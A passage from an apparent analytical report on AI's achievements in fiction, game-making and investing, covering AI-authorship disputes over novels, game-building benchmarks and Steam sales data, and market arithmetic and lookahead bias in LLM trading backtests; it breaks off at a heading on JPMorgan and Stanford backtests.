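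She works so fast for commercial reasons. In an interview with *The Guardian*, quoted in Slashdot's *AI-Generated Books Confront Publishing Industry With Big Questions* (2026), she said that Amazon's recommendation software favours authors who publish a book at least once a month. She also knew of authors who hired more than a dozen ghostwriters, so AI made an existing practice much cheaper.

Hart says she has sold more than a million books and earned more than $1 million. An earlier newspaper profile, which Chakrabarty and colleagues cite, reported that she produced more than 200 novels in a year and sold roughly 50,000 copies, or about 250 per novel. The two totals are hard to reconcile unless the larger one covers her whole career or her sales rose enormously in 2026. An author who sells 250 copies of each book can make a living by publishing many books, without having a bestseller.

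### One success in 200 attempts

Suppose that one in 1,000 of a producer's novels reaches a bestseller chart. This is generous for self-published books. US authors released 3.5 million of them in 2025, according to The Week's *When bots write books* (2026), and no major chart has room for 3,500 new titles a year. If each book's chances are independent, the probability that at least one of 200 novels succeeds is

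1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18

or about 18%. A novelist with the same odds who wrote one book a year for 40 years would have a 4% chance. The producer is more than four times as likely to have a bestseller, although neither writes better books than the other.

News coverage adds a second selection effect. If 50 producers used the same model in the same way and each published 200 such novels, about nine of them would have at least one bestseller. Reporters would interview those nine rather than the other 41, and each of the nine could truthfully say that AI had written a bestselling novel.

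A second bestseller is much more informative than the first, because a producer with these odds has under a 2% chance of two or more among 200 novels and about a 0.1% chance of three or more. Having no bestseller tells us much less, since the same producer has an 82% chance of that result.

Raw text for the 200 attempts would have cost about $600 in 2025, at about $3 per 100,000-word novel from a commercial model. Editing, covers and advertising cost far more. Because generating text is so cheap, a count of attempts should ideally include discarded drafts.

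### Bestseller lists and the case of *Daggermouth*

No acknowledged AI-written novel appears to have reached the *New York Times* bestseller list by December 2026. The Manifold prediction market *Will a book claimed to be written by an AI*, on whether such a book would make the list before the end of 2025, resolved to "no". The closest case in 2026 is a novel whose author says she didn't use AI.

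H. M. Wolfe first self-published *Daggermouth*, a dystopian romance. Pan Macmillan calls the British edition, published in March 2026, an instant *Sunday Times* bestseller (Pan Macmillan, *Daggermouth* page). A US hardcover followed on 28 July. It entered the independent bookshops' hardcover fiction list at No. 10 (Authorlink, 2026) and *Publishers Weekly*'s at No. 1 (WTOP, *US-Best-Sellers-Books-PW*, 2026).

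At about the same time, Will Oremus reported in *The Atlantic* that the study of Amazon sales had flagged *Daggermouth* as partly AI-written. Pangram reportedly scored the book as 60% AI, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's blog post *AI book witch hunt* (2026). The computer scientist Mohit Iyyer told Oremus that such a score was "almost statistically impossible" for an entirely human book. Oremus conceded there was no definitive proof, and Wolfe denied the accusation. Many readers on TikTok defended her, and some pointed out that an earlier hit in the genre had faced similar accusations because its author wrote so fast.

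Iyyer's argument works well against random errors, because Pangram would have to misjudge hundreds of passages independently, but it is weaker against a systematic error. If something about a writer's style resembles AI prose, the detector could misjudge most of her passages for the same reason. Romance may be especially prone to this, since its readers want familiar scenes and AI models have learned from many of them. The public evidence doesn't settle whether Wolfe or the detector is right about *Daggermouth*, so it is unclear whether a partly AI-written novel has topped a national list.

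### Books that publishers dropped

In March 2026 Hachette cancelled the US edition of Mia Ballard's horror novel *Shy Girl* and discontinued the British one over suspected AI use. The Week's *Shy Girl and the 'uncertain new era' of AI books* quotes *The New York Times* as saying this appeared to be the first time a major publisher had withdrawn a commercial novel over evidence of AI use. One of Wolfe's defenders on TikTok says Ballard blamed an editor for putting AI text in the book. The University of Liverpool's *A popular horror novel was pulled over AI concerns* (2026) notes that Hachette never said definitively how the book came about, and that there was still no consensus.

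The next dispute involved far more money. Fourteen publishers bid for the US rights to *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body*, a crime novel by Jerry Falade, a graduate student born in Nigeria. The Week reported that he signed with a Macmillan imprint for more than $2 million. Bransford (2026), in *$2.5 million book deal canceled over A.I. suspicions*, gives the value as $2.5 million for two books. The Week describes the novel as "stunningly good", but the deal collapsed in July after Falade's agents told the publisher that they could no longer support the book because of concerns about AI. Falade says he used AI only for research.

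In November the agent Sara O'Keefe dropped Kathryn O'Connor Mertens after publishers in several countries had bought her love story, *Wild Horse Country*. In a letter to colleagues, which the Substack writer Kathleen Schmidt reproduced, O'Keefe wrote that O'Connor Mertens had supplied eleven drafts and a notebook of plans, and had assured her when she signed that she had not used AI. Schmidt asks why the AI detector Pangram flagged the book if two other detectors did not. O'Connor Mertens denies using AI and says her drafts and handwritten notes prove that she wrote the book, according to The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book*.

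These cases don't establish that AI wrote any of the novels, but they make the lack of a known AI-written *New York Times* bestseller weaker evidence that AI cannot write one. O'Keefe's contract with her clients forbids the use of AI, and an author who admits to using it risks losing her agent and her publisher, as well as any readers who avoid books labeled as AI. An openly AI-written novel therefore has little chance of getting the editing, printing and publicity that most hardcover bestsellers receive.

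The Falade auction would be remarkable evidence of AI's ability if AI had written much of the book, because editors at 14 publishers would have judged AI prose worth bidding for. But Falade says he wrote it himself, in which case the auction shows only his own talent. The same uncertainty about authorship affects short fiction. Literary Hub's *Is It or Isn't It?* (2026) discusses an article in *The Atlantic* by the novelist Vauhini Vara, who claimed that the winner of the Caine Prize, an award for African short stories, had used AI to write his entry.

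### What readers prefer in short passages

In experiments, researchers know who wrote each text, so they don't have to prove authorship. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon asked writers from leading US graduate creative writing programmes to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors, including the Nobel laureates Han Kang and Annie Ernaux. They gave the same task to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

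The judges were 28 of these trained writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers. They compared one human passage with one AI passage at a time, without knowing which was which. For each pair, they chose which was better written and which was closer to the author's style. The experiment produced 10,920 judgements.

In the first round, the models received instructions and some examples of the author's writing. In the second, the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT for 30 of the authors by training it further on each author's complete works.

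| How often judges chose the AI passage | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Better written, prompting only | 27% | 57% |
| Better written, after fine-tuning | 58% | 70% |
| Closer in style, prompting only | 29% | 51% |
| Closer in style, after fine-tuning | 74% | 80% |

The paper reports its main results as odds ratios, which look more dramatic than percentages. Here, an odds ratio is the odds of choosing the AI passage divided by the odds of choosing the human one, so the ratio of 1.87 for writing quality among trained writers corresponds to the 58% in the table. The percentages for prompting alone are converted from the paper's odds ratios in the same way.

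Trained writers strongly preferred human work before the AI was fine-tuned, and fine-tuning changed their preferences the most, partly because it removed habits such as frequent clichés. General readers preferred the AI's writing even without fine-tuning, although they agreed with one another only slightly more than chance. A popular novelist needs to please general readers, so the result is quite favourable to AI as a writer of bestsellers.

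The AI beat other writers at imitating Han Kang, after training on everything she had published in translation, which is not the same as beating Han Kang herself. Imitation is also a narrower skill than having a style of one's own, which made the 50 authors famous. Chakrabarty and colleagues reply that their task required original composition as well as mimicry, because the writers and the models had to write a new passage from detailed instructions about its content.

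A 450-word passage is 0.5% of a 90,000-word novel. Readers can judge from it whether the sentences are good, but not whether a clue in chapter 2 pays off in chapter 30. The researchers acknowledged that the models of the time couldn't control plot, theme and quality over thousands of words, and expected later models to manage it. They put the median cost of fine-tuning and generating text at $81 per author, excluding the human work of turning raw output into a publishable novel. The models in the experiment were far weaker than those of December 2026, so the results probably understate what AI can now do with a short passage.

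### Plot, coherence and style over a whole book

AI can now produce text as long as a novel. For *Who Wrote the Book?* (2026), a study of how to detect AI ghostwriters, researchers had ten models write books that averaged 49,000 words. Human judges rated one book per model and gave scores above 4 out of 5 for coherence, fluency and relevance to the outline, but they read only five random passages from each book. According to the study, texts this long make it difficult to follow the story consistently. The scores therefore show that the passages made sense, which is much less than a novel has to achieve.

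Researchers can also have AI judge the whole text. *From Personas to Plot* (2026) compared four methods of generating stories of 20 and 100 pages by having AI models mark faults and give scores. The researchers then read samples of these judgements and generally agreed with them. But agreeing with a criticism is easier than finding the fault unaided, and this check cannot reveal faults that the AI judges missed.

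AI judges can also score stories too highly. *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026) tested NarraWorld, a scaffold that keeps a structured record of a story's world and of what each character knows. Human readers gave its long stories 84 out of 100 for plot, 86 for coherence and 82 for style and creativity. Stories written by simply giving the model all the earlier text scored higher for coherence, at 88, but only 72 for style and creativity. Across the 15 stories in the comparison, automatic scores averaged almost 6 points higher than human ones. Automatic and human scores agreed least on style and creativity, where human readers also disagreed most with each other.

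These results suggest that keeping a long story consistent is now a manageable engineering problem, while style is still harder to produce and measure. They don't show how the stories compare with a good human novel, because every method compared used AI.

*Fabula* (2026), which describes a writing assistant built with professional writers, reviews earlier research in which professional writers made more specific complaints about AI fiction: repetition, clichés, missing subtext, and moralistic or predictable endings. Readers notice repetition and predictable endings only over many pages, so these faults matter more in a novel than in a 450-word passage. *Fabula* also notes that newer models appear to write better, so some of the complaints may be out of date.

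Critics can be harsher. The Spectator Australia's *Book publishers must fight back against AI* (2026) calls AI prose intelligent at first glance but empty on a closer look, and says its fatal flaw is a lack of vulnerability. The critic was describing prose they recognised as AI, so the judgment is weak evidence about AI prose that passes as human. The complaint about vulnerability also recalls Geoffrey Jefferson's demand for real emotion behind a sonnet, which better sentences could not satisfy. Still, half of the 258 British novelists surveyed in 2025 thought AI was likely to replace their work entirely, according to the University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work*, and writers and publishing insiders considered genre authors the most at risk.

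Chakrabarty and colleagues compared whole AI books with admired human ones by measuring how much of each book consisted of rare expressions. They counted an expression as rare if it was at least five words long and appeared in at most five other books and nowhere in a huge sample of the web. Rare expressions made up 41.6% of the text of the top-selling books with substantial AI text, 37.2% of the top sellers with no AI text, and 19.1% of books that had won or been nominated for major literary prizes.

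By this measure, successful AI novels are much closer to successful human genre novels than either group is to prize-winning fiction. That fits a market where readers want familiar phrases and scenes. The researchers point out that the measure does not test quality, since distinctive wording can be bad and a fine novel can use common phrases. But the result gives no sign that AI has moved from competent genre writing to the originality people admire in the best novels.

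A better test would give readers complete novels, some by AI and some by established authors in the same genre, without telling them which were which. It would record how many readers finished each book, whether they wanted the next one, and what they remembered a month later. Critics could judge the same books separately, since the most popular novel may not be the best.

### Which version of the feat AI has achieved

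AI has very probably met the weakest commercial standard for writing a bestselling novel, since with a person directing it, it can write a substantial part of a self-published genre novel that sells tens of thousands of copies. The evidence for particular books comes from an AI-text detector rather than from their authors, but the detector flagged too many strong sellers for false positives to explain them all.

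"Bestseller" usually means a book on a national list, and no book acknowledged to be AI-written has made one. Making a list looks feasible for a novel that AI drafts and a skilled person plans and edits, because such books already sell in the necessary numbers and general readers like the prose. The main obstacle may be that the publishers who could put an openly AI-written book on the hardcover list don't want one.

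There is no documented case of an AI choosing the idea, writing the novel, selecting the final draft and reaching a national bestseller list without human direction, let alone repeatedly. There is also no good evidence that any AI-written novel equals the best human ones. Hart's 370 books don't show either, because she plans each one herself and aims to satisfy romance readers rather than to write a great novel.

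## Games: what AI-made games have achieved

Unlike a novel, a video game is a program that must respond correctly to whatever the player does. A hit also needs art, sound, rules that stay interesting for many hours, testing with players, and publicity. AI agents are now good at much of the programming, and developers widely use AI for pictures, voices and translation. Agents are worse at making controls feel right and at judging whether a game is fun.

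Two human-made hits show how much work a successful game can take. The Star's *They spent years creating a game about mutant cats* (2026) reports that Edmund McMillen and Tyler Glaiel worked for six years on *Mewgenics*, a strategy game that sold 500,000 copies in 36 hours. Its 1,200 abilities and 900 items have to combine in interesting ways without one combination beating everything else. How To Market A Game describes a team of seven who took exactly a year to make a game about running a ranch. They built a prototype for a game jam, a contest to make a small game in a few days, and announced the game a week later. They released a demo in December 2025, so strangers could try the game long before its launch in July 2026. It sold 242,000 copies on Steam.

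### Benchmarks for game-building agents

Three benchmarks from 2026 score games that agents build from written descriptions. None covers marketing, and their scores can't be compared with each other because the tasks and scoring methods differ.

*GameCraft-Bench* (June 2026) tests AI agents on 140 tasks in a game engine, the software that handles a game's graphics, physics and input. GPT-5.5 scored 39.49%, close behind the leader, with 54% for core mechanics but only 39% for depth of content. Agents could often make part of a game work but struggled to produce a complete one.

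*GameXpert-Bench* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, August 2026) had 15 models build 97 browser games, each from a single request and an empty folder. An automated evaluator checked whether the required features worked ("completeness") and how much the model had added beyond them ("richness"), while people judged the visuals and player experience. Claude Opus 5 came first with 79.7 out of 100 overall, scoring 94.4 for completeness and 72.4 for player experience. It scored 10 points higher than Claude Opus 4.8 for completeness and 22 points higher for richness, but only 0.4 points higher for player experience.

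The same benchmark tested how well agents repair bugs by planting 19 to 27 of them in each of 50 working game levels. Agents did worse when they had to find the bugs themselves than when they were given a list of them. This is a serious weakness for an agent working alone on a new game, because it would have no such list.

*3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026) introduced a harder test in November. Each of its 108 tasks covers one part of a popular commercial game, such as a boss fight or a race, and agents have to find or generate their own 3D models. A typical build took between 2.6 and 7.9 hours, depending on the AI model. The researchers tested the code against a fixed list of requirements and had an AI judge rate recordings of play. People also played two games built for the same task, without knowing which AI model had made which, and voted for the better one.

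They converted the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a strength β. The probability that players prefer a game by system *a* to one by system *b* is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_a − β_b))

A system has an expected win rate of 50% against an opponent of equal strength and 73% if its strength is 1 higher. The last column below shows each system's expected win rate against an average opponent.

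| Model | Code meets requirements (out of 100) | Playability, AI judge (out of 100) | Expected win rate, human players |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 64.7 | 68.4 | 69% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.4 | 69.5 | 69% |
| Kimi K3 | 59.8 | 64.9 | 26% |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.2 | 54.9 | 36% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 met the requirements about equally well, but players liked Astra's games far more. This may be because the models debugged differently. According to the development logs, Kimi spent 63.5% of its debugging on checks that never display the game, while OpenAI's models spent about 90% on full builds and live tests, where bad camera angles and broken controls show up. Controls were a common weakness. In 86% of all the games, the AI judge scored the responsiveness of the controls lower than the clarity of the menus and instructions.

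These votes compare AI-made games only with each other, so a 69% win rate doesn't show that anyone would pay for the winning games. Bai and colleagues also didn't test any Claude models, although Claude models took the top two places in *GameXpert-Bench*.

### Rebuilding existing games

AI has done much better at rebuilding games that already exist. Studios sell games as machine code, which is very hard to read, and hobbyists work backwards from it to readable source code that they can change. Teams of volunteers used to spend years on this, but by October 2026 hobbyists were using AI to do it. 404 Media's *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (2026) reported that decomp.dev, a site for this hobby, was closing because AI had broken the hobby's community.

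TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) explains that decompilation suits AI agents because software can check the result against the original. In the strictest version, the rebuilt code has to compile to identical machine code. If it doesn't, the agent can look at the difference and try again without asking anyone, as often as its budget allows.

Nobody has an equivalent check for fun. A program can confirm that a sword does ten points of damage, but developers need players to find out whether the fight is exciting and still is in the tenth hour. That feedback is slow and expensive to get, and each tester can give only one first impression of a game.

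### Cotra's two forecasts

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who researches and forecasts AI progress, made two predictions about what AI could design from a one-paragraph prompt by the end of the year. She scored them on 13 August on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026).

She gave about an 80% chance to a decent visual novel, a simple game in which the player reads an illustrated story and makes choices. It had to offer at least two hours of play and be about as good as the "trashiest" visual novels on Steam that still work and have at least dozens of buyers. She gave about a 20% chance to a much better game, such as an original text adventure with ten hours of play that she considered as good as *Counterfeit Monkey*, or an original visual novel clearly better than *Long Live the Queen*.

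*Counterfeit Monkey* lets players turn one object into another by removing letters from its name. In *Long Live the Queen*, players choose lessons for a young princess, who can die in many ways if she has learned the wrong things. Both games need many choices and consequences to fit together, so an AI would need more than good prose to match them.

Cotra used two AI models, Fable and Sol, to help score the forecasts. Both rated the easier forecast as having probably come true, citing visual novels on Steam advertised by their makers as almost entirely AI-made. PC Gamer's *Steam Week in Review* describes one such game, *Android Who Dreams of Stars*, which uses AI for its "artwork, sound, story, localization, and store assets". Its developer had released 11 games since 2020. Cotra suspected that most of these AI-made games had taken more human work than writing one paragraph, but thought that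 a good general-purpose scaffold could probably meet her terms. She therefore judged the feat feasible but did not identify a game that had achieved it.

The harder forecast was clearly not met in August, and no game released since then appears to meet it. The best evidence on short prompts comes from 5 August, when the programmer Simon Willison gave Claude Fable 5 the text of a four-year-old tweet describing a game about a raccoon heist. The model built the whole game and, according to Willison (2026), did "a pretty good job". The game comes much closer to meeting Cotra's one-paragraph rule than the Steam games do, but it falls far short of ten hours of *Counterfeit Monkey*.

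### The best-selling AI-made games

The first famous commercial success was a simple multiplayer flight simulator that the Dutch entrepreneur Pieter Levels made with AI coding tools in February 2025. It ran in a web browser, and within 17 days Levels said it was earning $1 million a year, largely from companies that paid to advertise inside it, though that figure was a projection from a few weeks of income. Levels also had hundreds of thousands of followers on X, so the money partly reflected the size of his audience.

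*Slotbound*, released on Steam on 13 November 2026, is much better evidence. GamesRadar+'s *A solo developer's first game made $1.3 million on Steam* reports that it sold more than 200,000 copies in six days and made $1.33 million in its first week, before Steam's cut. Its reviews were 91% positive. It peaked at 32,770 simultaneous players on 18 November, according to 方 (2026), in *獨立遊戲導入生成式AI立功 首週吸金破4000萬元*.

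The developer works alone under the name Optima Arch and had never released a game before. *『スロットバウンド』* (もぐ水, 2026), a Japanese trade article, says the developer had almost no development experience and spent about eight months making the game with AI coding tools. The developer says work began just over a year before the launch.

In *Slotbound*, players pull the lever of a slot machine, and matching symbols summon fighters who defend against waves of enemies. Each fighter has a random trait, and one fighter can absorb another and inherit its skill, so players experiment with different armies for the next boss. もぐ水 thinks the game caught on because of these choices. The rules behind them are probably the most important part of the game, but it's unclear from the published accounts whether the developer or the AI came up with them.

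The developer calls *Slotbound* "AI-assisted" and used generative AI throughout its development. According to its Steam page, AI made some of the art and promotional images, and people reviewed and refined everything the AI produced. *Slotbound* is therefore a good example of AI helping a near-beginner make a hit, but it doesn't show that AI can make one alone.

*Slotbound* is easily a hit by the games trade's standard, but it is still small next to what most people would call a hit. *Meccha Chameleon*, a $5 game made by two people, passed a million sales in four days and 15 million in a month, according to Windows Central's *The viral hit of 2026 has sold 15 million copies* (2026).

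The strategy game *Defilade* may become a second success. It was "vibe-coded", meaning that its maker described what the program should do and AI wrote the code. Carless (2026), in *AI usage & Steam games*, lists it as the unreleased Steam game that attracted the most new wishlist entries in the week to 7 December. Adding a game to a wishlist is free, so the ranking shows interest rather than sales.

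Some much larger totals for "AI games" are misleading. GamesRadar+'s *Steam games that openly use generative AI earned $660 million this year*, which covers 2025, includes *Call of Duty: Black Ops 6* and *Stellaris*. Large human teams made both games and used AI for only part of the content.

### Steam games that disclose AI

Since January 2024 Valve has required developers to disclose AI-generated content on a game's Steam page. By December 2026, GaugeDB's *Steam games with AI disclosures* counted 18,890 games with a disclosure, or 13.3% of the games it had checked. The share was 1.3% for games released in 2023, 20.1% for 2025 and 41.0% for 2026 so far. For October 2026 alone it was 49.9%, according to a community analysis of 63,600 releases cited in CriticalPixel's *Steam AI Disclosures Hit 49.9% of New Releases* (2026). Art was the most common use, according to 松本's *Steam新作の生成AI使用、2026年10月は約半数が開示*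 (2026).

A game needs a disclosure whether AI made a single icon or most of the content. Carless (2026), in *How Invokyr sold ~250k copies with... Jumanji horror cool?*, points out that developers don't have to disclose AI help with code, and that some may admit only to minor uses. A game that AI programmed from start to finish could therefore carry no disclosure if people drew the art. So the counts measure how common AI content is, but are a poor guide to how many games AI mostly made.

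The most detailed sales analysis is *Three years of AI on Steam*, in which the blogger fragwyz examined all 53,597 games released on Steam between July 2023 and July 2026. Because older games have had more time to collect reviews, fragwyz compared games released in the same month. Games with an AI disclosure were about 55% as likely as other games to reach 100 reviews, or very roughly 3,000 sales, and this ratio had not improved in two years.

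Only 138 of about 9,400 games that disclosed AI use had reached 1,000 reviews, the industry's threshold for a hit. That is about 1.5%, half the rate for all games released in 2025, though many of the AI games had been on sale for only a few months. AI games' share of Steam's sales still grew, from 3–6% in 2024 to 10–27% in late 2025 and 2026. fragwyz attributes the growth to the number of AI games rather than their quality. The share also varied widely from quarter to quarter, because the top two AI games routinely earned 45–79% of all AI games' revenue.

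This doesn't prove that using AI halves a game's chances of success. AI lets people finish games they couldn't have finished before, and a beginner's game is likely to sell badly with or without AI. AI also helped program an unknown number of the games without a disclosure. A fairer test would compare games by developers with similar experience and budgets, and record how much of the work AI did.

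### Elon Musk's promise

In October 2025 Elon Musk wrote on X that the game studio at his company xAI would release a great AI-generated game before the end of 2026. By early December 2026 the studio did not appear to have released one.

In the meantime, Musk had shown demonstrations, including a 3D shooter that xAI's model Grok 4.6 built in 48 hours (Jin, *Grok 4.6 за 48 часов создал 3D-шутер*, August 2026). *Forget GTA 6 (ahem)* (Allan, September 2026) described a game in the style of *Grand Theft Auto* that Grok 4.7 had made from one prompt. Musk said that Grok would be able to make "photo-realistic and physics-precise games".

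The demonstrations are evidence that Grok can quickly produce a 3D game that runs, but weak evidence that it can make a great one, because a short video can't show whether players would enjoy the game for a whole evening. If xAI releases a game by the deadline, people will still have to agree on what counts as "great" and find out how much of the work xAI's staff did.

One earlier forecast was that a game built around interacting with generative AI would become a breakout success in 2025. *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions* scored it as wrong and found that no such game had been even "halfway decent". The forecast was about AI that runs inside a game while people play, which is a different problem from using AI to make the game.

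### Why there are so few AI-made hits

One explanation is that AI still isn't good enough. In *Vibe Coded Games Experiments*, Sweigart (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 in July to make simple games such as Tetris, Snake and Solitaire. Some worked well, but he wouldn't have paid 99 cents for any of them. *Post-mortem of my failed attempt to vibe-code a metroidvania game* describes a beginner's attempt, abandoned after about 40 hours, and concludes that AI can't make up for not knowing how to use a game engine. That conclusion seems too strong, because the developer of *Slotbound* was also close to a beginner but kept going for at least eight months.

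The benchmarks are better evidence that AI models lack ability than one person's failed project is. Claude Opus 5 put many more features in its games than its predecessor did, but people enjoyed playing them only slightly more. Kimi K3 wrote code as correct as GPT-6 Astra's, but players preferred Astra's games.

Another explanation is that developers have not had enough time. Models as capable as Claude Opus 5 became available only in 2026, and a developer who started with one in August and took a year would release the game in August 2027. Most of the sales data up to July 2026 therefore comes from games made with weaker tools, as fragwyz acknowledges. Many more games seem to be coming. In the December newsletter, Carless cites data on Roblox, a platform where users make games for one another. The number of new games that reached at least 25 simultaneous players rose from about 2,000 in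 August to 7,885 in one week of November, and he links the increase to vibe coding.

Lack of time will become a weaker explanation if hits don't arrive soon, because AI is also supposed to shorten development. If it is the main problem, AI games released in 2027 should be well above 55% as likely as other games to reach 100 reviews. If the ratio stays the same as the tools improve, the cause is more likely to be AI's lack of ability, players' resistance, or a growing number of beginner developers.

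Some players resist AI in games. Gamepressure's *Reddit users call for a way to hide Steam games* reports that some want a setting to hide AI games. Barr (2026), in *Meet the Google Exec Trying to Convince a Skeptical Gaming Industry*, says that Google Cloud's head of games faces a harder job selling AI to players than to studios. A game can also lose publicity because of this resistance. The Indie Game Awards withdrew their Game of the Year prize from *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33* after the game's studio confirmed that it had used some generative AI.

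But *Slotbound* disclosed its use of AI and still sold 200,000 copies in six days, so player resistance to AI does not always prevent a hit. Resistance also can't explain the results of *3D GameDev Arena*, where every game was AI-made and players didn't know which model had built it. How much this resistance reduces sales is hard to estimate, partly because some buyers never saw a disclosure. fragwyz found that 22% of AI games with significant revenue had added a disclosure only after release.

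*Slotbound* shows that AI tools are already good enough to make a modest hit when a person directs the work, so the main obstacle to such hits is probably lack of time. Lack of ability more likely explains why AI hasn't designed a game as good as *Counterfeit Monkey* on its own. An agent can produce a text adventure far faster than a person can, so if the best models could design one that good, someone would probably have published it already.

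## Investing: whether AI can consistently beat an index fund

To beat an index fund, an investor has to do better than the average of everyone who owns shares in that market, so someone else has to do worse. Two investors can't both gain from the same mistake in a share price in the way that two good novels can both find readers. An AI system's record therefore depends on who is trading against it, and those traders increasingly use AI too.

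### The arithmetic of active investing

In *The Arithmetic of Active Management*, Sharpe (1991) divides a market's investors into two groups. Passive investors hold every stock in proportion to its market value, and active investors hold anything else. Passive investors earn the market return before costs. The market return is the average of the two groups' returns, weighted by their money, so active investors as a group must earn it too. They also pay more for research and trading, so after costs the average actively managed dollar earns less than the average passive one.

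Some active investors can still beat the market, as Sharpe says, but others must trail it by the same amount before costs. This limits how far AI could beat the market as more investors use it. Suppose human active investors trail the market by one percentage point before costs. If AI runs a tenth of the active money, it beats the market by nine points on average. If it runs half, it wins by one point, and if it runs nine tenths, it wins by about 0.1, which is less than most funds charge, even though its skill could be the same in all three cases.

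Pedersen (2018), in *Sharpening the Arithmetic of Active Management*, objects that Sharpe assumes a market that never changes. Companies issue new shares and buy back old ones, and index providers change which stocks they include, so even passive investors have to trade. Active investors can gain from those trades, and as a group they can be worth their fees, though they still compete with one another for most of their gains.

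### Why research can still pay

If investors couldn't profit from studying companies, they wouldn't pay to do it, and prices would stop reflecting what research uncovers. Grossman and Stiglitz (1980) conclude in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* that prices can't reflect all available information when information is costly, because some reward has to remain for the people who collect it.

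In their model, a trader can pay a cost *c* to learn something about what a share will pay out, or can pay nothing and infer what she can from its price. As more traders pay, the price reveals more of what they know, and each has fewer uninformed people to trade with. The gain from research shrinks until it only just covers the cost. Rearranged, their condition for this balance is

c = (1/2a) × ln(V_price / V_research)

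Here *a* measures how much traders dislike risk. V_price is the uncertainty about the payout that remains for someone who sees only the price, and V_research is the uncertainty that remains for someone who has paid for the research. As the cost of research falls towards zero, the ratio falls towards one, so anyone can learn nearly as much from the price as from the research.

AI makes research much cheaper. The first investor to use it well can profit because everyone else still pays the old cost. But once everyone can analyze every company report for a few dollars, the model predicts that prices will reflect most of the information in them. An AI analyst could therefore be better than any human analyst of the 1990s and still trail an index fund.

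### Renaissance's Medallion fund

A fund can beat the market for decades, and the best-known example is already computerised. Renaissance Technologies' Medallion fund trades with mathematical models that the firm's scientists designed. It earned an average of 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018 and never had a losing year before fees, according to Institutional Investor's *Famed Medallion Fund Stretches Explanation to the Limit Professor Claims*. Morningstar's *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other* (2020) puts the return after its very high fees at 35–40% a year, enough to turn $10,000 into about $100 million in 29 years.

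Luck could explain the 31 profitable years in a row much more easily than the size of the returns. If an ordinary fund makes money in three years out of four, its chance of such a run is about one in 7,500, and there have been thousands of hedge funds. But the fund's returns averaged 66% a year, far above anything the market returned over that period.

Medallion's success depended on more than good predictions. According to The 7 Circles' *Renaissance*, Gregory Zuckerman, who wrote a book about the firm, credits plentiful cheap borrowing, better data, talented staff and a willingness to cap the fund's size. A cap helps because buying too much of a stock pushes up the price before the fund has finished buying. The same post quotes a description of Renaissance's other two funds as doing well but nothing out of the ordinary, so the firm did not repeat Medallion's results in every fund it ran.

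The Medallion fund's record shows that computer models can beat the market for decades when experts build them for that purpose, but it doesn't show that a general-purpose AI can.

### How long a record has to be

The usual measure of a steady advantage is the information ratio, an investor's average yearly excess return divided by the standard deviation of that excess from year to year. After T years, the statistic that tests whether the average could be chance is roughly

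t = information ratio × √T

and a *t* of 2 is the same bar as twice the standard error. An investor with a ratio of 0.5, which is good, can expect to reach it after 16 years, because 0.5 × √16 = 2. The manager in the earlier example, who needed 36 years, had a ratio of one third.

Even those periods are often too short. After 16 years the skilled investor's *t* averages 2, so about half of investors with her skill would still fall short. She would need about 32 years to have an 80% chance of passing.

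Unskilled investors can also look skilled when enough of them try. Suppose eight AI models enter a contest, none has any skill, and each has an even chance of beating the index in any year. One model's chance of doing so three years running is 1/8. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one of the eight does it is

1 − (7/8)⁸ ≈ 0.66

or about 66%. The winner could then advertise that it had beaten the market every year since it began.

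The results of real AI models are probably not independent, because the models learned from similar text and see the same news. If all eight always bought the same shares, the chance of a three-year winner would fall to 12.5%, but all eight would then win together. That would look like overwhelming evidence of AI investing skill, even though it came from a single lucky bet.

### How a backtest leaks the future

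Researchers run backtests on past years to avoid waiting 16 years for results. This works badly for language models because they have read about those years. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) gives the example of Kodak, whose share price tripled in July 2020 after news of a government loan to make drug ingredients. A model's training text probably includes both the announcement and the next day's reports of the price jump. If a researcher shows the model the announcement and asks what the shares will do, a correct answer may come from memory.

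Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna how particular shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. The rank correlation between its guesses and the actual moves was 0.69. For periods after its training ended, the correlation was only 0.25, which could be due to chance.

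A model's memory of its training data can also produce simulated profits. In a second paper, *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training*, Wang (2026) had AI agents trade before companies announced their earnings. An agent based on Google's Gemini that could see company names gained 0.33% per announcement in the period before its training cutoff and lost 0.26% per announcement after it. In *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, Li, Wang and Ma (2026) developed a method that weakens a model's memories of past prices while it answers. The method cut the average simulated return of the most affected of five models by 67.1%.

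A cleaner remedy is to train models only on text from before each trading date. *DatedGPT* (2026) compared such models with versions that had seen later text, using both to simulate trading on the tone of news. One model's Sharpe ratio, the return above cash divided by its volatility, was 3.20 without later text and 3.65 with it, so memory explained only part of the simulated success in that test. But 3.20 is extraordinarily high for a real fund, and a strategy that trades often on news depends heavily on how quickly it can trade and at what price.

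Wang uses a simple trading rule with no AI to show how much timing alone can matter. The rule buys a share after good earnings news and bets against it after bad news. When Wang matched headlines to prices by date, the rule made 0.32% per trade, partly because it traded on evening headlines at that afternoon's closing price. When Wang delayed the trades until the next morning's opening price, the rule lost 0.07% per trade.

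The list of shares can also leak information about the future. Wang's test used 56 companies that are large today. Anyone who had held equal amounts of all 56 in 2020 would have made 40.1%, compared with 17.2% for a fund that tracks the S&P 500, because the list leaves out companies that later shrank. An AI choosing at random from the list would, on average, have beaten the fund.

### Backtests by JPMorgan and Stanford

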